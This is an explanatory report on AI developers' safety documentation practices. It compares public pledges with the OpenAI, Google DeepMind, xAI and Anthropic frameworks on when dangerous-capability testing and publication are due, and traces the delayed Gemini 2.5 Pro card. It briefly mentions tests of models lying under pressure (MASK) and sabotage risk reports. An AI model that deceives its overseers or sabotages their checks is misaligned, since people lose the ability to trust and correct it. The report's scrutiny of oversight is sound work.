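# Why AI developers skip or delay safety documents when they launch a model, and whether the reasons hold

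## What safety documents are and what developers promised to publish

A safety document is a public report on how a company tested a particular release of an AI model for dangerous or harmful behaviour. The companies that build the most capable models usually publish one when they release an important new model. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (Llama) and xAI (Grok). Sometimes the document comes weeks after the model or is never published. The company may then say that the release is experimental, that the model is not at the limit of current capability, that it only updates a model that already has a document, or that the results are on their way. How good such a reason is depends partly on what the company had promised. The promises are far more precise about what the documents will contain than about when they will be published.

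### The kinds of document

The oldest form of safety document is the model card, which researchers first proposed in 2018, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). *Policy Cards* (2025) lists its usual contents as the model's intended use, evaluation data, performance figures and known limitations. A system card covers the model plus the filters, instructions and tools around it, and concentrates on risks and the safeguards against them. Meta argued for this wider scope, saying that risk arises in the whole system, so a card on the model alone gives buyers too little information.

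Developers do not keep to the distinction. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page describes its documents as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, and these can be as long as a short book. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of the cards for 28 models from nine developers, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

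Safety results can also appear in a framework report or a technical report. Most large developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for, when they test, and how they respond to the results. A framework report shows how close one model came in those tests to the levels the developer treats as dangerous, and which safeguards the developer added. A technical report describes how the engineers built the model and how well it performs, and may include a safety chapter of any length. Developers can combine the system card and these two reports in one file or publish them separately, so a model launched without a system card may still have a safety document.

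Even documents with the same name differ a good deal. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety section, with biological and cybersecurity tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 had the most detail on how the model behaves when it acts on its own. xAI's for Grok 4.1 dealt mainly with refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, while Meta's for Llama 4 gave much of its space to the environmental footprint and fine-tuning. The paper also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% described the model's architecture, and about 65% had something on safety evaluation, though it was often superficial. Information on how to use a model appeared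 under 97 different headings. Because the sample reaches well beyond the big developers, the percentages are little guide to what those companies publish, but they do show that readers can infer almost nothing about a document's contents from the name "model card".

### Who reads them, and why the date matters

Regulators and outside researchers read these documents, as do institutions such as hospitals and schools that have to decide whether to build on a model. Ordinary users sometimes read them too. When the newsletter Transformer reported in spring 2025 that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, one reader commented that they had been using the model all week and now had to work out whether it was ethical to continue.

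In this report, launch means the day people outside the company and its chosen testers can first use a model, whatever the release is called. The lag is the number of days from launch to the first safety document for that release. A hospital that adopts a model during the lag relies on marketing. To add anything useful, an outside tester needs to know what the developer already tried, on which version of the model, and with which safeguards switched on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, asks evaluators to disclose whether their results come from a version other than the released one. It also asks for a timeline from running the tests to releasing the results, including who received them at each stage. Without that timeline, readers of a safety document published six weeks after launch can't tell whether the tests informed the decision to launch or came after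 it.

Transformer went further, saying that without a card, outsiders have no idea whether Google did any safety evaluations. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson told Fortune the company had tested the model before release. A missing document is therefore not evidence of missing tests, but it leaves the public with only the company's word and nothing to check it against during the weeks when many people are trying the model for the first time.

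It is also hard to tell later how long after launch a document came out. Google DeepMind's page gives a single "published or updated" date for each model card, so readers can't work out from it when a card first appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro launched in late March 2025, for example, and the date now listed for its card is 27 June 2025.

### Three public pledges

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found them notable for explicitly targeting frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current capability. On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. On 21 May 2024, at a summit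 in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments secured further commitments from 16 companies, including xAI, which had not been among the original seven.

Later disputes depend on the exact wording of the developers' promises. That wording comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan publishes, and AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

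| Pledge | Releases covered | What developers should publish | Date for a model's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, July 2023 | "all new significant model public releases within scope"; in scope are models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks, results of adversarial testing | None |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems" | Much the same list, plus risks to human rights | None, but reports should be "kept up-to-date" |
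| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses; "public transparency" on risk assessment | None; only the safety framework has a deadline |

The White House scope clause can be read as setting either a fixed threshold or a moving one. It gives examples of the "current" frontier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If the threshold is fixed at the July 2023 frontier, practically every flagship model since then has passed it. If it moves, a model has to beat everything else on the market on the day it comes out, and a developer whose model only ties with the leader doesn't have to publish a report. Nolan and Kahn used the moving threshold and still judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope, which is hard to dispute because Google itself announced that the model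 led common benchmarks. The Seoul definition also covers ties, since a model only has to match the best.

The White House commitment to publish reports does not specify when they are due, but other passages in the same document suggest publication by launch day. Its preamble describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", and explains that this means testing them and making the results public. The reports are meant to include the adversarial tests used to judge "the model's fitness for deployment", which a company does before it deploys. The stated purpose is for users to understand the systems they use. A developer that publishes a month late can say it followed the wording of the commitment, but it would find it much harder to argue that it served this purpose for anyone who used the model during that month.

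The G7 code is worded more softly (organisations "should" do things, in proportion to the risk) but is more definite about testing, which should happen in particular before a system reaches the market. It has no equivalent of the report. Its one real addition is the clause on keeping documentation up to date, which weakens a developer's case for relying on an old card for a new version if nobody has revised the card.

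In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a scheme under which companies describe how they follow the G7 code. It invited first reports by 15 April 2025 and welcomed yearly updates, according to an OECD release carried by IEU Monitoring (2025). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The reports cover an organisation's general practices, so a company could file one every year and still release a model with no card.

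The Seoul commitments contain the only firm publication deadline in the three pledges. Signers had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be publicly transparent about how they do so. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase the danger, or reveal commercial secrets, "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", as AGORA reproduces the text.

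That exception is narrow. It applies only "insofar as" disclosure does the harm, so a developer can cut the details of a test on pathogens but should publish the rest of the document. It should still share whatever it cuts with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate". The text doesn't specify who should receive what. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) takes up that question for the period before a model is finished. The exception also doesn't justify a delay very well, because a trade secret that is too sensitive to publish on launch day is usually still too sensitive three weeks later. The plausible case for a delay is a security flaw that the developer has found but not yet fixed, though even that would explain a gap in the card better than a missing card.

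Two pledges from autumn 2026 still set no deadline for publishing safety documents. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions no report to the public. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), signed on 9 November, commits developers to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, but does not say when. Its signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

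None of the pledges on this list requires a developer to publish a model's report by a particular date. Any deadline has to come from the developer's own framework or a statute.

### Three kinds of justification

The reasons developers give come down to three claims, and each needs different evidence.

One reason for not publishing a safety document is that the duty to publish does not cover the release. If that is right, the developer never has to publish one. For instance, Google DeepMind's page has no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote saying that the company released it "as an experimental model only". To judge such a claim, a reader needs the wording of the rule and the facts of the release.

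Another reason developers give is that, although the model needs documentation, an earlier document already provides it. This claim is the easiest to check, because anyone can read the document and judge whether its test results still apply to the model now on sale. That depends on how much the developer has changed the model since the tests.

The remaining claim is that the company will publish the document later. A company that says this concedes that the document is due and has not been published. Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that its model card was "forthcoming", and it had still not published one when the article appeared a week later. Since the pledges contain no date, a promise like this is almost impossible to break. A date makes the promise more credible, and without one readers can only judge it by the company's record with earlier promises.

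Developers sometimes call a release exempt and also promise a card for it. They may be choosing to do more than their commitments require. But if a company thinks it must publish the card, the exemption does not explain the delay.

### Three questions to ask of any reason

Three questions help test a developer's reason for skipping or delaying a safety document: whether the developer's own rules exempt the release, whether it has treated similar releases the same way, and whether its factual claim is true. The rules come first because a company can fairly ask to be judged by what it promised. They aren't enough on their own, because the company also wrote them and can leave them vague. Past practice shows how the company interprets its rules when it isn't under pressure. The facts matter because an exemption for small updates doesn't apply if the update is large.

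In a hypothetical example, a company called Northlake launches a model called Heron 3.5 on 3 March with no safety document. When asked why, the company says that Heron 3.5 is a minor update and that the Heron 3 card, from November, covers it.

Northlake's framework requires new tests and a new report only when a model is substantially more capable than the last one tested, so minor updates are exempt. When Northlake released Heron 2.5, which it also called minor, it still published a four-page addendum (a short document that updates an earlier card) on launch day. Skipping the addendum this time breaks no rule, but the change from past practice suggests that something besides the rule, perhaps a hurried schedule, explains the omission.

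According to Northlake's launch post, Heron 3.5 solved 62% of a set of hacking exercises, compared with 35% for Heron 3. Northlake had rated the risk of cyberattacks as low in the November card because Heron 3 failed most of those exercises. The update is not minor for the capability behind that rating, so the exemption does not apply, and Northlake's own framework required a new report. If the new score had been 36% and little else had changed, the reason would have held, though Northlake should still have explained why it departed from its habit of publishing an addendum.

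## What each developer's own framework says about when to test and publish

The public pledges give no date, so the developers' own safety frameworks are the next place to check. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic and Meta have all published frameworks, which they revise often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

The frameworks share a basic design. Each company picks a few severe harms, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and defines a capability threshold for each, the level at which a model would make that harm much more likely. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company is supposed to have suitable safeguards in place before release. Most of the text in these frameworks is instructions for the company's own staff. The rules about telling the public usually take up a paragraph or two, and xAI's latest version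 has none.

### Testing and publishing are separate duties

A duty to evaluate requires a company to run certain tests on a certain release, and a duty to publish requires it to let outsiders see the results. A company that tests a model carefully but keeps the results private has met only the first duty. A company can also publish a long model card on launch day and still fail the duty to evaluate, if it did not run the cyberattack tests its framework required.

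In the Northlake example, a single rule required new tests and a new report for a more capable model. The real frameworks mostly have separate rules for testing and publishing, with separate triggers, and people arguing about a missing document often have different rules in mind. For instance, Google's assurance to Fortune about Gemini 2.5 Pro addressed testing, while the complaint was about publication.

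OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) requires automated tests on every covered model before deployment. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The public doesn't see this report, but OpenAI should already have the main results written up by launch day. If a card for a covered model comes out weeks later, either the company launched before doing the tests it requires of itself, or something other than those tests delayed the card. Editing, removing sensitive details, and preparing the parts of the card that the framework doesn't cover all take time. Those are weak grounds for a long delay, though they don't imply that the launch was premature.

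### Which launches require testing

OpenAI's testing rule covers any launch or update with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report (the internal document on a model's protections) already deals with the risk. The framework's examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any agent (even one that only employees use) that substantially extends what AI can do, and big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

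The general rule and the examples don't quite match. "A plausible chance" is a prediction that somebody has to make before the tests, and a new model that OpenAI expects to fall well short of every threshold would be exempt. Yet the examples include "every frontier model", without that condition. Whether the framework requires tests for a release therefore depends largely on whether it is a frontier model, a term OpenAI explains only by naming two, o1 and o3. The argument over GPT-4.1 also centred on that term, although OpenAI launched the model on 14 April 2025, one day before the date on version 2, when an earlier "beta" framework was still in force.

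Google moved in three steps from a general intention to a rule tied to launch. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, stated only that the company intended "to evaluate our most powerful frontier models regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It required a check before release only for models that had reached a capability threshold. For those, an internal body had to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough, before "general availability deployment". Gemini 2.5 Pro came out under this version, so Google could have launched it between two rounds of regular tests without breaking the framework.

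Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, replaced this on 22 September 2025. It commits Google to a risk assessment "for the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". It also ties the check on safeguards for models at a threshold to external deployment instead of general availability. This leaves less room for an early public release to avoid the check because the company does not call it generally available.

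Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, requires the assessment to come "prior to the first external deployment". Under the old wording, Google could have argued that an assessment finished a week after launch was still "for" that launch. A footnote in 3.1 allows an exception for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if the appropriate internal body accepts the remaining risk. The glossary limits these to small, private releases for particular groups, so the exception doesn't cover a model that anyone can try on a public website, whatever Google calls the release.

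xAI started with pass marks and no schedule. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, sets two numerical conditions for deploying a model. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Numbers this definite are welcome, but the MASK limit is generous, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The framework also has no rule on which versions xAI must test, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular release had to meet these conditions afresh.

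The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December 2025, mentions reviews before deployment that cover benchmark results and how well the safeguards work. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June 2026, makes evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". That is hard to reconcile with another passage in the 2026 framework, which commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. The framework requires some evaluation before every public release, but it doesn't specify which tests are enough for an update.

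Anthropic's older policy first required evaluations every three months, according to the policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024, to avoid rushed work that would underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. The delay made little difference to safety, but Anthropic could identify and report it because the policy set a specific interval. Google's commitment to test its models "regularly" sets no deadline against which to measure a delay.

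Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, completely rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first policy had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, argues that if Anthropic paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. It also says that Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic instead promises to explain publicly, in Risk Reports, why it thinks the risks of its models are justified, which shifts much of the policy's emphasis from the duty to evaluate to the duty to publish.

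### When an update needs new tests

Developers now improve a model several times between major versions, so the rules for updates matter at least as much as those for new models. OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include incremental updates "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Read literally, "unexpectedly" excludes a large improvement that OpenAI had expected, although the general rule would still cover one that brought a new threshold within reach. A footnote adds that if a model was below the High threshold, the lower of OpenAI's two, its fine-tuned or compressed versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

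Because OpenAI exempts risks that a Safeguards Report already covers, its rule for updates becomes less demanding as its models become more dangerous. Once the company has treated a model as High for biology and protected it accordingly, a more capable version with the same protections has only the top threshold, called Critical, left to reach. The exemption has some logic, because the safeguards are already in place. But they were designed around an earlier model, and a new test would help establish whether they still suffice for a stronger one.

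Version 3.0 of Google's framework requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google checks for these changes with general benchmarks in areas such as coding and reasoning. The requirement lasts until Google retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Version 3.1 adds the condition that Google must believe the improvement "could materially undermine the justification" for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

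After an assessment puts a model far below Google's threshold for cyberattacks, an update might raise the model's score on a coding benchmark from 40% to 60%. If that increase is material, version 3.0 calls for a new assessment. Under version 3.1, Google can agree that the increase is material and still skip the full assessment if it believes the model remains well below the threshold. It may run a lightweight version of its dangerous-capability tests to check.

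The change is defensible, because a model that has become much better at translation doesn't obviously need another round of bioweapons tests. Google can also point out that the stated purpose of reassessment in version 3.0 was already to address the same concern about the risk justification, and that staff could skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". But the second condition requires a judgement about how dangerous the model is, which is what the full assessment is meant to find out. Version 3.0 applies to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a reasoning mode that Google released before April 2026, so Google's argument from a safety buffer (the gap between an alert threshold and the capability threshold above it) has to be valid under that version's wording.

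Version 3.1 also defines what counts as a new model, which Version 3.0 did not because it had no glossary. Two releases are versions of the same model if their basic abilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". This definition makes sense for engineering, but it puts some very large improvements on the lighter track. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a "version" can now differ from its predecessor as much as a new model once did.

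The 2026 frameworks from OpenAI and xAI have a similar screening stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. xAI's June 2026 framework has nearly the same passage. Under both, the company "may" run these evaluations when it releases an updated model, among other occasions. None of the three companies commits to publishing the results of its screening, so when an update comes without a new safety document, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed a quick check or the company ran none.

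### What the companies promise to publish

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises the public that it "will release information" about its results "for major deployments". The information should include the scope of the tests, the results for each category of dangerous capability and the reasons for deploying the model. For a model above the High threshold, it should also describe the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property.

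OpenAI's framework doesn't define "major" or give a date. It also uses a different word, "covered", for deployments that need testing, so a release can require testing without requiring a report. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that it tested a model in line with its framework but didn't have to publish a system card. To challenge that, a critic would have to argue that the deployment was major. A flagship model offered to every customer plainly is, but the answer is less clear for a model available only to software developers.

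The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes much closer to setting a deadline. For the models it covers, OpenAI writes that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This most naturally means launch day, though "other reporting" could include a blog post. The framework covers models that meet certain legal definitions, which include thresholds for the computing power used in training. The *Preparedness Framework* does not use those thresholds, so its older promise about major deployments still applies to models outside the definitions, but that promise sets no date. OpenAI presents the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California's law, so failing to follow it could have legal consequences. Critics accused OpenAI of this kind of failure over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

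For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates an existing report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether an update is due. It won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. The last exception makes sense when the new model arrives on time with its own report, but if the launch slips, readers are left with the old report for longer than expected.

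Google's frameworks contain no comparable promise. In versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the disclosure section is mainly about informing governments. Google aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a capability threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It may also consider telling other outside organisations. Google can release a model without ever publishing a card for it and still comply with its framework, so compliance is a poor defence against a complaint about a missing document. Google's duty to publish has to come from the White House and Seoul pledges, or from the law.

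Google DeepMind's practice is better than its rules. On its frontier safety web page, the company refers readers to its safety reports for full evaluation results and tells them that the results are "summarized in our model cards", but it doesn't specify when either document will appear.

xAI has become firmer about testing and vaguer about publishing. In both 2025 versions it wrote that "we may publish" certain kinds of information, including benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences" on "new major releases". An audience could be a regulator, a big customer or the public. In the June 2026 version even this has gone, and what remains is a statement that the results of risk assessments "will be documented". Filing them on an internal server would satisfy that.

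xAI's website makes a firmer commitment. Its *Trust & Safety* page states, without a "may", that the company publishes "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models", covering limitations and safety evaluations as well as capabilities. The page still gives no date for publication, and it is easier to change quietly than a numbered policy. But having told customers that it publishes these cards, xAI can hardly object when they ask for a missing one.

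Anthropic's October 2024 policy committed it to "publicly release key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", without sensitive details. Since version 3.0 of the policy, the main public document has been the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes with some redactions, for example about its training methods. Each report covers the combined risk from all of the company's deployed models. The May 2026 revision also refers to "off-cycle updates" about individual models, so a model launched between two reports can get its own update. A Risk Report is a framework report in the sense used here, and a reader who wants the limits and test results of one model still needs its system card.

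When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Commitments like this are easy to miss because they aren't in the policy, but they count as much as any other when Anthropic explains why a document is or isn't due. The policy also leaves the requirements of laws such as California's to separate compliance frameworks.

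### Which version applied when

Judging a release fairly means using the rules in force on the day it launched, so the table gives the relevant wording from each version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* operates alongside the *Preparedness Framework* and does not replace it.

| Framework | In force | When tests are due | What it promises to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | From 15 April 2025 | Before deploying any frontier model, or an update with an "unexpectedly significant" gain | Results for "major deployments"; no date |
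| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 2026 | Before deploying a model that the Californian or EU rules cover | Details "when a model launches" |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 4 February to 21 September 2025 | "Regularly", for the most powerful models | Nothing to the public |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | 22 September 2025 to 16 April 2026 | At first external deployment; again after a material improvement | Nothing to the public |
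| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | From 17 April 2026 | Before first external deployment; again if an improvement could also undermine the case for accepting the risk | Nothing to the public |
| xAI, August 2025 | 20 August to 29 December 2025 | No rule on which releases | "May publish" results |
| xAI, December 2025 | 30 December 2025 to 29 June 2026 | Review before deployment; no rule for updates | "May publish" results |
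| xAI, June 2026 | From 30 June 2026 | Before public release; smaller tests optional for updates | Nothing; results "will be documented" |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 to 23 February 2026 | At six-month intervals | "Key information" on evaluation and deployment |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | From 24 February 2026 | Specific tests not fixed in advance | Risk Reports on all deployed models, with updates on single models |

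Some well-known releases came before the rules that critics cite against them. When METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the industry's frameworks in March 2025, OpenAI still had its beta version and xAI had only a draft. xAI launched Grok 4 that July, before its August framework. Not having a final framework doesn't excuse either company from the Seoul commitments, but critics have to rely on those commitments or the earlier text.

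Meta had a Frontier AI Framework by April 2025, when OpenAI said the framework had helped shape OpenAI's own criteria for which capabilities to track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among twelve developers' policies in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* names Meta as one of five companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines approached. Llama 4 dates from April 2025, so the older version applies to it.

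### Who decides what the words mean

Many of the triggers depend on words that somebody inside the company has to interpret. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the testing rules cover a model when this is unclear. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on every launch, and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These roles cover testing and safeguards, but the framework does not specify who decides whether a deployment is "major" and so needs a public report.

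Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils as examples of the bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance but names none of these councils and refers to structures and reviews only in general terms. It leaves the decision to skip an assessment for a low-risk release to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new section "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. The objection is sound, although naming a council would not help much if its decisions stayed secret.

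xAI's 2025 versions assign risks to "risk owners" without identifying who approves a launch. Anthropic's policy has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version, and in April 2026 the company gave a further role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of its shareholders. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Across all five developers, the Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and "clear decision authority".

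The meaning of "frontier model" also varies. Google's 2026 glossary defines it as a model whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google's best model therefore always qualifies, even when competitors are ahead. A small, cheap Google model may not qualify, even if it would have led the industry two years earlier. The Seoul commitments instead compare a model with the most advanced models in the industry. A company that says a release is not a frontier model should say which definition it is using, because the release can meet one without meeting the other.

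Companies have a reasonable case for leaving some of this open. A fixed number can quickly become outdated, and a test score that signals danger this year may be ordinary the next. Precise rules also lead to embarrassing breaches. Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility after reporting small lapses, including being three days late. A company that had promised only to test "regularly" would have had no lapse to report, so companies have an incentive to write vague rules.

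A developer can keep the flexible wording and still let outsiders check how it applied the rule. When Google decides that an update brings no material increase, or OpenAI decides that a deployment isn't major, the company could publish that decision on launch day with the figures behind it. One paragraph would usually be enough. None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Google or xAI requires such a disclosure.

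## Experimental, preview and beta labels

A developer that calls a release experimental can argue that its safety document isn't due yet, because the document is due when a model gets its full release and an experimental version is not a full release. If both premises are true, the developer doesn't have to publish one until it drops the label, however many people use the model in the meantime.

Whether the two premises are true depends on what "full release" means. If it means general availability, the stage at which a company offers a finished product to all its customers, then an experimental version is not a full release. But none of the public pledges ties a report to general availability. The White House commitments cover "public releases" and the G7 code simply "releases". If a full release is instead one that the public can use, then the first premise, that a report is due at full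 release, fits the pledges well. The second premise, that an experimental version is not a full release, is then false for any experimental version that is open to everyone. The argument only works if "full release" changes meaning between the two premises.

Version 2.0 of Google's framework, which applied in spring 2025, comes closest to supporting this argument. It used general availability as a cut-off only for approving safeguards, not for publishing documents.

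### What the labels mean

None of the common labels has a standard definition. The table describes how companies have used them.

| Label | Who can use the model | Price | Usage limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental (Google) | All users of Google's developer service, and sometimes of its consumer app | Usually free to developers | Tight |
| Preview (Google) | Much the same people | Usually paid | Sometimes tighter than for a finished model |
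| Research preview (OpenAI) | Varies; for GPT-4.5, at first subscribers paying $200 a month and paying developers | Varies | Vary by plan |
| Beta (xAI and others) | Anyone from a few invited testers to all subscribers | Free or paid | Vary by product |
| General availability | All customers | Standard | Standard |

In documentation from just before the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google told developers that experimental models were "available for all users" but "not for production use", so companies shouldn't build them into products customers rely on. Google could replace an experimental model without notice and didn't guarantee that it would ever become a stable one. It released these models to gather feedback and get updates to developers quickly, but also to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google", which is a marketing purpose and needs a large audience.

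At the time, Google blurred the line between experimental and preview models by labelling its experimental models "Preview" in the menu of AI Studio, its website for trying out models. *Gemini Models*, a copy of Google's documentation from 2025, has a separate entry for previews and says they "may not be suitable for production use". By mid-2026, Google had changed the wording to say that previews "may be used for production", usually with billing switched on and at least two weeks' notice before withdrawal.

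A "research preview" can have a large audience. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022. "Beta" traditionally means nearly finished software that users help to debug, but xAI used the label for Grok 4.20, a new version of its main model.

Experimental, preview and beta labels help customers judge whether a model will change or disappear, but they don't indicate how dangerous it is or how carefully the company tested it.

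### Gemini 2.5 Pro from launch to technical report

Google used the label to explain the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Press accounts differ on some dates, so the table uses Google's posts and documents where they establish the date.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days after launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March | Google launches Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for developers and paying app subscribers | 0 |
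| 29 March | Google opens it to free users of the Gemini app | 4 |
| 2 April | A spokesperson tells Fortune that a model card is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 3 April | A Google director says there is no card because the release is experimental | 9 |
| 4 April | Google starts selling the model to developers as a public preview | 10 |
| 16 April | Google publishes the first model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds the results of dangerous-capability tests | 34 |
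| 6 May | Google releases an updated preview | 42 |
| 9 May | Google updates the card to cover it | 45 |
| 17 June | Google makes the model generally available and links to a technical report | 84 |

Google launched the model as an experiment but presented it as the best in the world. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer, and scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from hundreds of specialists. That was the highest score for a model working without tools. Kavukcuoglu added that prices would follow within weeks for customers who wanted "scaled production use", so Google was already preparing to sell the model when it launched.

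Google quickly widened access to the experimental model. By 28 March, it was announcing the model to users of Workspace, its office software (Google, 2025). A day later it opened the model to free users, as Android Authority's *Google is now letting free users try out Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) reported on 31 March. According to TIME, the app had hundreds of millions of free users, and Google wrote on X that it wanted its most intelligent model in "more people's hands asap".

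Google gave two different accounts of the missing card within two days. On 2 April a spokesperson, as quoted by Nolan and Kahn, did not cite the experimental label and referred to tests run "before the model was released", thereby conceding that 25 March was a release. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. According to TIME's summary of her explanation, Google puts out an experimental model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves the model before its production launch, and then publishes a card with the results of safety tests it has already run.

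The next day Google began charging for a public preview of the model with higher usage limits, while the experimental version stayed free, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Free users of the developer service could send 5 requests a minute and 25 a day, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview pricing* by the software developer Simon Willison. Paying customers could send at least 150 a minute and 1,000 a day, and the biggest spenders had no daily limit. Prices started at $1.25 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word).

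Both versions had the same date in their names, 03-25. A footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, confirms that the model the card had originally called "Preview" was the experimental one from March. Google had changed the label, the price and the limits for the paid product, but had not improved the model.

### The card of 16 April

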